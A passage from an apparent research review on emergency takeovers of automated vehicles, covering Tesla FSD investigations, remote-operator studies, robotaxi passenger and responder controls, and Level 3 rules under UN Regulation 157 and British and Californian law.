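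A supervising driver should not need a warning to notice thick fog. Glare is harder, because a driver in sunglasses may see the car ahead well and not realize that the camera cannot. In some of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The driver would then have to notice that the car was not slowing down, with no signal to show whether the system was reacting late or had failed completely.

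On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. It asked how many seconds pass between the system detecting poor visibility, warning the driver and disengaging, and requested Tesla's data on reaction times. It also asked how far away FSD can detect objects in smoke, which would help show whether a driver could rely on it near a wildfire.

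A 2024 Tesla update changed the warning for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. This is concerning because drivers in simulators responded faster to audible takeover requests, but those results cannot show how much the missing chime mattered in Tesla's cars.

The letter also asks Tesla whether public claims about FSD are accurate, including Elon Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe his statement have less reason to intervene when sunlight hits the cameras.

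Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and was still open in early September, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab is already under NHTSA investigation after launch*. An open investigation does not mean the cars are defective. Nine crashes cannot show how often FSD fails in fog unless we also know how many foggy trips went well.

Drivers' accounts can also mislead. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. If he was right, FSD did not stop for the cones and flares, and the car's driver monitoring did not keep him awake.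 If FSD was off, the crash is evidence about sleeping drivers but not about takeovers from automation.

### Test drivers and disengagement reports

California has also collected disengagement reports from companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads. These reports list occasions when automated driving ended because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. They do not count switching off at the end of a shift. An entry usually gives the date, the type of road, a short explanation and whether the person or the system ended automated driving.

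These reports include takeovers that prevented a crash, which crash files leave out. But a low disengagement count doesn't prove that the software is good, because a company can lower the count by testing on easy roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening. Uber, for example, expected its operators in Arizona to step in during an emergency only if a collision was imminent. A company with the same software but more cautious drivers would report more disengagements.

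Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds. A simple average of the four means would be at least about 1.40 seconds, because one is 3.10 and none is below 0.83. The overall average must therefore give more weight to manufacturers that reported more takeovers, and these evidently had faster drivers, so it is a poor guide to takeover times at a typical manufacturer.

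Manufacturers record such times mainly in test fleets, so most of these drivers were probably professionals. Test drivers are paid to expect failures and may know every junction on the route. Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. Someone who bought a Level 2 car to make commuting less tiring will rarely sit like that for an hour, and a Level 3 owner is not required to. Owners may therefore need longer to take over, for example if they first have to put down a cup of coffee.

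The operator in the Tempe crash had been trained and instructed to watch the road, but still did not see the pedestrian in time. Fast takeover times from test fleets are best understood as showing how quickly people can respond when they are watching the road, and owners will often be slower.

### Takeovers that leave no record

If the driver of a Level 2 car sees a stationary car in time and steers around it, there may be no damage and no report. Crash investigators therefore see many distracted drivers but cannot tell how many other distracted drivers looked up in time.

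Crash files alone cannot show how much higher the risk of crashing is for drivers looking at a phone, because they leave out the drivers who looked at a phone and didn't crash. Suppose 10,000 drivers approach a stationary car that their systems have missed, and ten crash, eight of them while looking at a phone. If 500 of the 10,000 were looking at a phone, their risk of crashing was 1.6%, compared with 0.021% for everyone else, or about 76 times as high. If 5,000 were looking at a phone, their risk was only four times as high as everyone else's.

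Recordings of successful takeovers on real roads, such as those Wang and Zhou reviewed, can fill only part of this gap. They cannot show how many takeovers prevented a crash, because the car might have braked by itself a moment later.

Even serious crashes can lack important data. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the Ford's sensors detected stored nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Ford's wireless data also did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag inflating, so the company learned of crashes later. NHTSA believes gaps in Tesla's internal data may have led the company to report too few crashes in poor visibility. NTSB's recommendations after the BlueCruise crashes included requirements to record crash data and notify others of crashes automatically.

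In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described federal filings on deaths in cars with one of Tesla's two Level 2 systems engaged. The filings are redacted, so the public can learn less from them than regulators can. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. With those figures, the agency could calculate crashes per mile, but not how many drivers braked in time when the system had missed something.

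## Remote operators and limited controls: user studies and trials

If nobody sits at the wheel, or the car has no wheel, someone else has to act in an emergency. This could be an employee watching a video feed, a firefighter with a special control or a passenger with a button. Researchers have tested versions of all three, but with few participants and rarely in conditions resembling an emergency.

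### From the request to the command

A remote driver steers and brakes the car directly, while an operator giving remote assistance sends an instruction such as "pass the obstacle on the left" and leaves the driving to the software. Tener and Lanir (2025) describe in *Guiding, not Driving* how a control centre could handle a car that needs help. The table follows their account and adds the most likely delay at each step.

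| Step | What happens | Likeliest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The car recognises that it cannot continue and asks for help | The car recognises the problem late or not at all |
| Queue | Software ranks the request by urgency and finds a suitable operator | Too few operators are free |
| Picture | The operator looks at video, a map and sensor data | Video arrives late, and the operator does not know what happened before |
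| Decision | The operator chooses a command, remote driving or a field team | The scene is hard to judge from a distance |
| Command | The instruction or steering movement travels to the car | The network is slow or fails |
| Execution | The car acts while the operator watches | The car stops again and needs another command |

A prototype wheelchair with a remote operator gives a rough idea of the technical delays. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, observed that the front camera's picture arrived about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds late and that commands took another 0.2 to 0.35 seconds. Even an operator who reacted instantly would therefore be 0.6 to 0.95 seconds behind events. A wheelchair at 2 km/h moves at most about half a metre in that time, but a car at 40 mph covers 11 to 17 metres. A robotaxi company has better equipment than this low-cost prototype, so its delays may be shorter.

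Delay is a bigger problem when an operator drives the car remotely than when the operator only gives it instructions. If a pedestrian steps out, a remote driver sees them late and brakes late, while a car that is only following an instruction can brake by itself. Remote drivers also can't feel acceleration, the slope of the road or the pedals' response.

When many cars need help at once, waiting for a remote operator delays them far more than network latency does. In the December 2025 power failure, cars waited minutes for an answer, and a faster video link would have saved them tenths of a second.

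The first step is the weakest in a flood, because if the car sends no request for help, the passenger has to find the call button, reach an agent and describe the problem before anyone can decide what to do.

Passengers can't easily tell whether a remote agent is driving the car or only assisting its software. During the power failure, Waymo's staff only had to confirm the cars' own plans, which is remote assistance. The Atlanta rider whose Waymo got stuck in water reported that an agent had to reverse it manually, which could mean that the agent steered or only told the software to back up. The difference would matter in deeper water, because software that has misjudged the flood once may also choose a bad path out.

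### Commands instead of a steering wheel

Tener and Lanir designed a tablet interface to find out whether commands could replace a remote steering wheel, and tested it with 14 people. Twelve had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in an army, and two had helped develop such systems. The prototype consisted of 175 screens made from simulated scenes in which police cars blocked the road, the car had to join heavy traffic, or an obstacle such as a tree lay in its way.

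The tablet suggests a few commands that fit the problem the car has detected, such as "Bypass from Left" or "Reroute". A second tab lists every command, in case the software has misidentified the problem. In video calls of about 90 minutes, participants clicked through the screens, explained what they saw and solved each problem in several ways.

Thirteen of the 14 participants thought that guiding a car by commands was realistic and desirable, though four of the 13 said it depended on the situation. One of them estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. The interface scored 2.78 on a usability scale from 1 (best) to 7, close to the average of 2.82 in 21 other studies. It scored worse than average on information quality, at 3.46 against 3.02. That is a concern for emergencies, because an operator who has just joined needs to understand the scene quickly.

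Four participants would have preferred a steering wheel and pedals for merging into heavy traffic. One said that if a motorcycle entered the junction, she would want to swerve at once. Several wanted a clearer version of the "Progress Slowly" command, because they could not tell whether the car would move a fixed distance and stop. In a flooded street, an operator would need to know how far the car would move.

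Participants gave opinions about a set of still pictures. They could not judge the speed of other vehicles, and the prototype mostly left out what happens after a mistake. Tener and Lanir did not compare commands with remote driving, and they say it is unclear whether commands save time, because the operator still has to watch the car carry them out. If operators have to watch until the car finishes, each one can help fewer cars during a storm than would be expected from the fleet's normal staffing.

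### When the operator may overrule the car

Tener and Lanir believe that a remote operator should sometimes be able to overrule the car's safety limits. In their terms, the operator may override a logical constraint but not a physical obstacle. If an animal blocks the lane and the car won't cross a solid line, the operator should be able to permit the crossing. The operator should also be able to overrule the car if it has mistaken a shadow for an object. But if the operator sends the car towards a wall or a deep puddle, the car should not obey.

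This rule would have suited the case of the Waymo at Redwood City, which could not follow the other traffic back along the freeway. An operator with the authority to suspend the traffic rule might have avoided the half-hour wait for an officer to drive the car.

The rule is harder to apply to water because a shadow and a puddle can both appear as a dark patch on the road, and a car that could always tell them apart would rarely need to ask the operator for help. Direction also matters, because a car already standing in a flood is surrounded by a physical obstacle, yet reversing may be its best option. A workable version of the rule would have to let the operator move the car out of a hazard but not further into it.

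The rule also doesn't help a passenger whose attacker is standing in front of the car. The attacker counts as a physical obstacle, and letting an operator override the car in that situation would endanger pedestrians whenever the operator misread a delayed image.

Tener and Lanir suggest that a passenger could help the remote operator by describing things the cameras do not show, or by getting out to remove a branch. A passenger beside a flooded street could tell the operator that the water reaches a pedestrian's knees. Because the operator would still make the decision, it would matter less if the passenger were a child or drunk, but a frightened passenger may describe the scene badly.

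### A steering device for firefighters

The fire crews in San Francisco needed to move robotaxis while the company's hotline was overloaded. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Next Generation Steering Device*, Xie and Lin (2025) worked with the car-safety company Autoliv to design a control for this purpose. HALOGRIP is a U-shaped steering control that sits in the dashboard of a robotaxi without a normal wheel. Its target date is 2035.

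A firefighter would scan an identity tag on the pillar beside the door to unlock the car, then scan it again on the steering unit. The control would rise out of the dashboard. Turning it left or right steers the car, tilting it forward accelerates, and tilting it back slows or reverses the car. A display projected in front of the driver shows the speed and instructions, and the buttons are large enough for someone wearing gloves.

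The device limits the car to 15 km/h. At that speed, the car takes 24 seconds to move 100 metres, which is fast enough to clear a path for an ambulance, but it would take four minutes to drive one kilometre away from a wildfire. Passengers also could not use the device to escape a wildfire, because they would have no authorised tag.

Xie and Lin interviewed four firefighters in Gothenburg, none of whom had dealt with a robotaxi incident. The firefighters wanted immediate control that did not depend on the company, and they worried that every manufacturer would put the controls in a different place. Those working on the ground preferred a stuck car to move away by itself, while commanding officers wanted it to stay put. Xie and Lin therefore called for both a way to freeze the car and an option for it to leave by itself.

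One firefighter compared the early concepts and trusted the traditional steering wheel most. To them, touchscreens and joysticks seemed more likely to fail or to change after a software update, and firefighters would use them so rarely that they might forget how they worked. This agrees with Bainbridge's point about skills that operators seldom practise. But HALOGRIP, though more traditional, has no pedals, so users would still have to learn a new way of controlling speed during an emergency.

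The user tests were small. An ambulance worker held two foam models and found the one with the lower pivot easier to understand. Another person went through the whole procedure with a foam model and a simulated display. He was unsure whether the door had unlocked, found the instruction stickers confusing and hesitated because there were no pedals. The display's guidance made him more confident. Xie and Lin changed the design in response, for example by making the steering unit come out automatically.

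These trials improved HALOGRIP's design, but no one drove a car with it. They do not establish the thesis's claim that responders could use it without training. Someone who tilts the control back to brake and keeps pulling might start to reverse, and trials with a foam model cannot show how often that would happen.

Xie and Lin required a design that let the car move within three minutes. The officer in Austin got into the driver's seat of a Waymo and cleared the road in less time than that, but the car had an ordinary steering wheel and the company answered promptly. HALOGRIP's main advantage would therefore be independence from the company rather than speed. It would keep that advantage in a power failure only if the car could check the firefighter's tag without a network connection.

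### The order of priority on a wheelchair

If several people can control a vehicle, it needs a rule for conflicting commands. Chandra and colleagues designed one for an electric wheelchair that a remote helper can drive for someone who has difficulty using a joystick. From highest to lowest priority, the order is:

1. the emergency-stop button, which the occupant or an attendant can press;
2. the chair's own sensors, which may stop it but never start or steer it;
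3. the occupant's joystick;
4. the remote operator.

If the chair's occupant moves the joystick, this overrides the remote operator's commands immediately and for a set period afterwards. The sensors can override both people's commands if an obstacle is less than 50 centimetres away in the direction of travel. If the front camera or the lidar fails, remote driving stops but the occupant can continue driving, because they may still be able to see where the chair is going.

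The design also handles a lost connection. The main computer sends a signal to a separate safety controller ten times a second. After half a second without a valid signal, the controller stops driving the motors, and after another second it applies the brake. Before the chair can move again, the remote operator must start a new session and deliberately re-engage the controls, so old commands cannot move it when the connection returns.

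Much of the system exists only as a specification. Chandra and colleagues built a small test vehicle with hobby motors, but they have not connected the system to a commercial wheelchair, tested its response to a lost connection, or run formal trials with disabled people. The emergency-stop button signals the safety controller rather than cutting the motors' power directly, so it works only if the controller is working.

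The lidar was tested in mist and dust and with a film over the sensor. In all 2,025 scans, it received at least one return from the area ahead. But a test rule for detecting nearby objects was triggered in all 147 scans without a target, because walls and furniture were within its range. The rule used a distance of 1.10 metres instead of the planned 0.50 metres, so this result does not give the chair's false-alarm rate. It does show that a sensor can work well in dust but be unable to tell a dangerous object from a wall.

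Robotaxi makers could copy the emergency stop at the top of this order more easily than the occupant's priority over the remote operator, because a wheelchair user knows the chair from daily use, while a robotaxi passenger may be 14 or unable to drive. A robotaxi's software could give the occupant priority for stopping and the operator priority for steering.

Stopping after half a second without a signal is also safer at walking pace than in traffic. If the network fails while a remote driver is taking a robotaxi through rising water, the same rule would leave the car in the flood. A car with working software could drive to safety before stopping, but only if it could detect where the water ends.

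### What passengers say and what they press

A field test in Seoul recorded some of what passengers wanted and some of what they did. People's wishes are a poor guide to their behaviour, so the two need separate evidence. In *A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) drove 28 people through the city for about an hour each. The participants believed the car drove itself, but a human driver sat behind an opaque screen. The researchers had told them a technician was on board for emergencies.

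After the first round, the researchers asked the 21 participants what they would do if the car behaved abnormally, for example by suddenly changing its route. Participants could give more than one answer, so the percentages are shares of the 29 answers rather than of the participants. About 12 answers (41%) were to contact a control centre, and about 11 (38%) were to force the car to stop. One participant said they would jump out if the car kept moving.

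During the ride, an alarm reported an accident ahead. The screen offered one button to halt the car and another to call the control centre. All the women tried to call, though the connection failed for a third of them. Two-thirds of the men pressed the halt button, and the other third pressed nothing. Yoo and colleagues interpret this as a difference between men and women, but only seven of the 28 participants were men. The finding that some people did nothing is more useful. One participant kept waiting without knowing how to respond.

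The participants also pressed a clicker whenever they felt anxious. The most common causes were other vehicles cutting in, turns close to other traffic, and pedestrians. These are ordinary events in central Seoul, and a human was handling them. The clicks suggest that a nervous passenger could be tempted to press a stop button at many points in a normal ride, although a click did not mean that the participant wanted to stop.

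The seven participants in the second round had more controls, including an emergency stop, a horn and a choice of three driving styles. They rated the emergency stop above five out of seven for reducing anxiety. The researchers intended it for both bad driving and toilet breaks, and pressing it again made the car continue. People who had used the button for routine stops would already be familiar with it in an emergency, but this use would also cause more stops in traffic.

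Anxiety was generally lower in the second round, but the test had seven participants and introduced several new functions at once, so it cannot show how much of the drop was due to the stop button. It also measured how reassured passengers felt, and a button may calm them even if they would not find it in time in an emergency.

### Looking for the emergency button

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 Chinese robotaxi users and took 22 rides themselves between October 2025 and January 2026. On one ride, Deng noticed that the car was driving unusually slowly. She panicked and wanted to stop it and get out, but saw no emergency button. Eventually she found a phone icon on the screen and used it to explain the problem to customer service. A remote safety driver then took over and stopped the car.

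The chain worked, although it began with a frightened passenger searching a screen. There is time for that search in a slow car, but not in one approaching water at 40 mph. The company gave Deng no explanation afterwards, so it is unclear whether the car was in danger. She may have noticed a real fault or made the kind of mistaken request that designers worry about.

The two researchers then looked more carefully for the emergency controls. Pony.ai's cars had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but nothing inside the car explained it. One safety video told passengers to press a door-release button in an emergency, while a sign on the door said to pull the handle twice. The cars had hammers for breaking the windows but no clear instructions for using them. The safety video did not play on every trip.

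One interviewee had looked for an SOS button and not found one. Another wanted a physical button to call for rescue because she feared a network problem might block an on-screen request. But that button would also need a network. Only a control that acts on the car itself, such as a brake or a door release, would work without one.

Not every passenger wanted more control. One woman who had taken 20 to 30 rides did not want to set the car's speed, because she thought she would be responsible if it crashed while going faster. A passenger with the same worry might hesitate to order a car through a red light to escape an attacker.

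The interviewees were aged 19 to 29, and 16 of them had used Baidu's Apollo Go, so their answers are weak evidence about older passengers or other services. Deng and He provide better evidence about the controls, because anyone in the same car would face the same contradictory instructions.

### Getting out without seeing the exit

Blind passengers cannot use printed signs or on-screen icons. For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision people (average age 56), in six groups, on drives in a minivan that simulated an automated vehicle. The participants discussed their needs during the drives and afterwards handled objects that represented different kinds of touch signal, such as vibration, warmth and resistance.

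The participants began with great faith in automated vehicles but needed information during the ride to build trust, and they preferred to receive it by voice. Touch signals often failed to help because participants were unsure what they meant or how to respond. In an earlier experiment that Ma and colleagues cite, blind and low-vision people also had to work hard to memorise vibration patterns. People escaping a vehicle in an emergency should not have to remember such patterns.

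A spoken instruction could tell the passenger that the car has stopped, which door faces away from traffic and how to open it. Another project had already built a prototype, PathFinder, that gives blind passengers cues about the exit and obstacles outside. In an emergency, the voice system might have no power or the cabin might be too noisy, so the door release also has to be easy to find by touch. Braille on the release helps people who read it, and a consistent position and shape would help everyone if the cabin filled with smoke.

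Ma and colleagues' minivan followed a planned route at legal speeds, so their study is good evidence of what blind passengers want to know during an ordinary ride, but not of how long they would need to find the door release in smoke. Seven of the 16 participants had driven legally before losing their sight. They may understand traffic well from its sounds and the car's movements, so their inability to drive now is not a good reason to discount their warnings.

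### Passengers who are asleep

Passengers must be awake to press a button, however well placed it is. The Seoul study's pilot was meant to find out what made passengers anxious, but those in the back seat soon became drowsy. Participants said sleeping was what they most wanted to do in a robotaxi. For the second round, Yoo and colleagues added a sleep mode that sounded an alarm 100 metres before the destination.

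The 911 calls about unresponsive riders show that passengers also fall asleep in real robotaxis. If a remote employee cannot wake a rider, the employee cannot rely on that rider to report floodwater or open a door.

An alarm could wake the passenger for a hazard as well as for the destination, but at 40 mph a sleeper alerted 100 metres before a hazard would have less than six seconds to wake up, understand what is wrong and act. The car or a remote operator must therefore be able to stop in time without the passenger's help.

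## What vehicles allow and what the law requires

Waymo and Tesla let robotaxi passengers request a stop and call for help, but neither lets them drive. European rules protect a Level 3 driver's ability to take over driving, while recent American rules focus on police officers and firefighters.

### What riders can do

Two company documents describe most of the controls. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) contains the passenger safety plan that the company submitted to California's regulator for approval in January. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) dates from September, when the car entered service in Austin.

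| Action | Waymo | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the car | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or a Stop button on the ceiling; in imminent danger, a full pull on the door lever |
| Change the route | New destination; the software chooses the roads | New destination; the software chooses the roads |
| Make a stopped car move | "Pull ahead", at the drop-off point | No equivalent in the rider guide |
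| Get out | Riders can pause the ride and leave, according to the company | Screen or light pull on the lever; full pull if there is no power or in an emergency |
| Call for help | Support, 911 and the horn | Support and 911 |
| Drive | Forbidden, even if there is a steering wheel | No steering wheel or pedals |

Cybercab passengers cannot drive the car in an emergency, but they can stop it with the Stop button between the ceiling lights. Pressing the button requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the rider to Tesla's support staff. Fortune (2026) reported that passengers have no way to take control in an emergency, which is true only of driving.

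This control makes the car look for a place at the side of the road before stopping, although Huxiu described it as an emergency brake. Tesla warns that finding a place may take longer on a highway. Waymo's "Pull over" works in a similar way, and the rider can cancel it.

Pulling over suits a passenger who feels sick, but it is less suitable near floodwater, because software that has failed to detect the water also chooses where to stop. In Atlanta, a Waymo drove into a flooded car park while trying to pull over.

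Tesla provides a stronger control for imminent danger. If the rider pulls the door lever firmly all the way up, the door releases mechanically and the car stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, though at high speed it might pull over instead. Neither company describes anything closer to an emergency stop for riders.

A light pull on the lever opens the door after the car has parked but does nothing during the ride. Tesla asks riders not to pull the lever fully in normal use because this can damage the window or trim. Riders can be as young as 13, and one who has learned to lift the lever gently may not realise in an emergency that a harder pull would stop the car. A full pull also unlatches the door while the car is still moving.

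The Cybercab's mechanical door release works without power, which could save someone whose car has stalled in a flood. But an unpowered door is heavy and does not stay open, and the windows don't open fully. Deep water would also press against the door, because it swings outward and upward. A rider should get out before the water reaches the door, if the current is slow enough to walk through.

According to Tesla's guide for rescuers, the *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), the car should also stop driving itself and park if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt or a door stays open. The rider guide warns only that the car might pull over or cancel the ride if riders misuse their seat belts. Parking is sensible on an ordinary trip, but during a wildfire, a passenger who unbuckled to help a child could leave the car stopped on the evacuation route.

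Waymo's riders may sit within reach of a working steering wheel. Waymo's *In-car features* allows them to use only the screens, seat controls and window controls. The company's safety plan lists touching the wheel as vehicle tampering. Depending on what happened, Waymo may end the trip, restrict the rider's account or report the rider to the police. A passenger who grabs the wheel to escape a flood therefore risks a penalty, and the wheel may not respond.

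The two companies also give different advice after a crash. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* tells riders to get out and move to a safe area if they can do so safely. Waymo has told them to stay inside with their seat belts fastened unless they urgently need to leave. Tesla's car should stop in its lane, while Waymo's *What to do after a collision* says its car may keep driving to reach a safe spot. Riders who use both services have to remember which advice applies, and a rider who has just felt an impact may mistake a Waymo's planned movement for a failure.

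### Waymo's advice to threatened riders

In a 2024 version of its help pages, Waymo told riders who felt threatened to call 911 immediately and said they could also contact its support staff. The company warned that the car might stay where it was until the police arrived, and that it might speak to bystanders through an outside speaker.

Doug Fulop's car stayed still in this way during the attack. The advice gives riders no alternative if a window breaks before the police arrive.

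In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, a Waymo spokesperson gave a longer list of options, including changing the destination and adding stops. These can help if someone is following the car, but not if an attacker is standing in front of it.

Waymo's January plan adds a horn that riders can sound from the screen or app, and a way for riders to tell staff that they need help urgently. Staff can also play messages outside the car, including one that asks people to back up so that the car can move. That may work on curious bystanders, but an attacker who wants to trap the passengers will learn from it that the car is blocked.

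When vandals smashed the windscreen of Sherman Watson's Waymo in May 2026, he could not sound the horn. Four months earlier, Waymo had described a feature that lets riders do so, writing that the car "may" prompt them to use it in unsafe situations. Possibly Watson's car never offered him the button, which would mean that the software has to detect an attack before the rider can call attention to it.

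A car can also travel a long way before support answers. Waymo typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds, and a car at 40 mph covers more than a kilometre in that time. Tesla advises riders in an emergency to call 911 before its own support line. Calling 911 brings help to the scene but does not reach anyone who can stop or redirect the car.

### What responders can do

Police officers and firefighters get more control than passengers, but usually only after the company agrees. Waymo's staff can switch a car to manual mode, as they did for the officer in Austin.

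Waymo's Event Response team can move a car remotely at very low speed over a very short distance. Waymo gives the example of moving a car from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. This could be how an agent reversed Rachael Knudsen's car out of the water in Atlanta. Axios reported that Waymo's ordinary remote assistants do not directly control the cars.

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the Model Y, which has a steering wheel. Responders first ask Tesla to move the car remotely. If that fails, a uniformed officer can show a badge to a camera on the door pillar, and a Tesla employee then unlocks the driving controls.

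The Cybercab has no steering wheel to unlock. Tesla's guide tells rescuers to ask Tesla staff for help with pushing the car or moving it a very short distance. If they roll it faster than 5 mph (8 km/h), the parking brake comes on. At that speed, moving it 100 metres takes 45 seconds.

People may be able to drive the Tesla Cybercab with a joystick on its touchscreen. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reports that two riders saw the joystick but could not move the car with it. Responders reportedly have to call Tesla and show a badge before the joystick works. This design combines the touchscreen, the joystick and the dependence on the company that worried the Gothenburg firefighters.

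Stopping a Tesla robotaxi is easier than moving it. Tesla staff can immobilise the car remotely, and responders should then "cage" it by placing obstacles at the front, back and sides where its cameras can see them. If responders cannot contact Tesla, they should cage the car first. Attackers in San Francisco have also held Waymos in place by obstructing them.

A Model Y robotaxi also pulls over when it detects an emergency vehicle following with lights and sirens. It parks, lowers its front windows and waits for a Tesla employee to move it or restart the automated driving. This is convenient for a real police officer, but Koopman's suspicious passenger, who doubts that the officer is genuine, would not want it. The passenger could call 911, but the car would already have stopped and opened its windows.

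Tesla's plan is more explicit than Waymo's about bad weather. Tesla does not intend its robotaxis to operate in flooding, heavy rain or hurricane-strength winds, or on icy roads. A car caught in these conditions is supposed to pull over and park, and staff can then recover the passengers. In California, Waymo is approved to operate in all rain and fog, but not in widespread snow and ice. Tesla's narrower limits should keep more of its cars away from floods, but they do little for a passenger already in one, because parking is the wrong response when the water is rising.

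### The industry's recommended stop and call

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within the SAE organisation, has published a recommended practice for passengers who believe there is an emergency. Its executive director, Edward Straub, explained it in WardsAuto. Companies should give passengers one or both of these features:

- An emergency stop sends the vehicle a command to come to a controlled stop. The company may restart it afterwards.
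- An emergency call connects the passenger to the company, whose staff can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over.

Straub compares them to the buttons in a lift. A passenger can stop the lift or ask for help, but does not operate it or supervise its machinery.

The comparison works well for medical emergencies and threatening fellow passengers, which seem to be what the group mainly had in mind. Straub assumes that the vehicle can handle its own driving problems and that passengers will intervene for unrelated reasons. But Elliot Slade wanted to stop his Waymo because it was driving through a closed freeway lane. A passenger whose vehicle is approaching floodwater it hasn't detected also needs to stop it because of its driving, and an emergency call may take too long to answer.

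The practice is voluntary, and because a company can choose either feature, it can follow the practice without giving passengers a direct stop control. The practice also lets staff restart a car that a passenger has stopped. This is useful after an accidental press, but a passenger who stopped the car because of deep water needs a chance to explain why before staff restart it.

Passengers also need to know when they may use the button. *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*, from Volkswagen's ride-sharing company MOIA, describes a support button and a separate red SOS/Stop button on test rides with safety drivers on board. MOIA warns that passengers who repeatedly use the support button unnecessarily may be excluded from the test. A penalty could reduce nuisance calls, but it should not apply to honest mistakes with the emergency button, or passengers may wait to press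 it until they are certain there is an emergency.

### Level 3 cars under UN Regulation 157

Level 3 drivers have much stronger rights to intervene than robotaxi passengers. UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems in countries that apply it, including EU members, Britain and Japan. The United States does not take part in this approval system. The regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which a 2022 amendment raised to 130 km/h. It covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

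When the system cannot continue, it issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the warning must escalate within four seconds and include a signal the driver can feel, such as vibration, unless the car is stationary. The car keeps driving during this period. If the driver still does not take over, the car may start a minimal-risk stop once ten seconds have passed since the request began, or sooner if there is a severe fault.

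Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in experiments, but it requires the car to sense the road far ahead. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The regulation requires makers to aim for braking of no more than 4 metres per second squared during the stop. Braking at that limit adds another 163 metres, for a total of about 524 metres, compared with 201 metres at 60 km/h.

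A car can easily allow that much distance before a motorway exit on its map. If an obstacle appears 100 metres ahead, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver. If the system does not detect a hazard, it does not start the countdown for the driver to take over.

The driver does not have to wait for a request. The regulation treats each control differently:

- Turning the wheel must override the system's steering if the driver exceeds a threshold of force and duration. The threshold varies with whether the driver appears attentive.
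- Pressing the brake harder than the system is braking must override its speed control.
- Pressing the accelerator may override its speed control, but the regulation does not require this.

The steering threshold prevents a knee or a drowsy driver's hand from accidentally changing the car's direction. The regulation requires the threshold to be reasonable but gives no figure. Manufacturers can therefore choose different thresholds, so the same pull on the wheel may have a different effect in another car.

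The car also checks the driver's attention by monitoring the direction of their eyes or head. This should prevent a driver from accidentally taking control while reaching for a bag. But it could cause problems in an emergency if the driver is looking sideways at an approaching fire instead of at the road or mirrors.

Another clause lets the system reduce or suppress any driver input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision. This could prevent a crash if, for example, a driver who has just woken up steers towards a lorry in the next lane.

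The clause is less helpful when the driver knows about a danger that the car has missed. Suppose she sees deep water ahead and swerves towards the hard shoulder, where a car has broken down. The system detects the stopped car but not the water, so it may resist her steering and keep her heading for the water. Braking would be safer because it is less likely to create a new collision risk, unless another vehicle is following closely.

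The driver can also switch the system off with a dedicated control and drive manually, but the regulation lets the car delay handing over during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed. These exceptions are reasonable on a motorway, where the system usually has a better view of nearby vehicles than a driver who has been watching a film. However, they leave the driver with the least authority when she and the car disagree about what is dangerous.

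### A driver's duty under British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person who can take control, but is not currently driving, the "user-in-charge". While an authorised system is driving, this person is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

A takeover request starts a "transition period" under the Act. The user-in-charge must take control before it ends or can lose the immunity. The Act doesn't set the period's length in seconds, but it requires the approval rules to allow enough time to prepare. The rules must also ensure that the car keeps driving itself during the period and deals safely with a user-in-charge who does not respond. Much of the detail depends on further regulations.

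These rules make the driver's duty clear when the car recognises a problem, but they are less helpful when it fails to detect a flood. Without a request to take over, a user-in-charge who is watching a film has no general duty to notice the water. If she notices it and takes control, she becomes the driver and is responsible for what she does next. She would probably still intervene to save herself, but in a less obvious emergency, the prospect of losing the immunity could make her wait to see whether the car reacts.

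The Act also allows services in which no occupant has to be ready to drive. A licensed operator is then responsible for overseeing the journey. This relieves blind or sleeping passengers of duties they could not perform, but it does not give other passengers any control of the vehicle.

### American rules for responders and cars without controls

California has focused on the people outside the car. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an official emergency message.

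A 30-second deadline for answering calls would be a large improvement on the 53 minutes that one dispatcher spent on the line to Waymo during San Francisco's power failure, if companies can meet it when many calls come in at once. But an employee could answer in time and still be unable to move the car, leaving the street blocked.

The two-minute rule also requires a faster procedure than the one in Tesla's 2025 plan. Under that plan, responders would phone in their badge number, the reason for the closure, and its latitude and longitude. Tesla would then block the area within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of that point for roughly an hour. Such a circle can cover one burning building, but a wildfire front or a flooded river would need a larger area and frequent updates.

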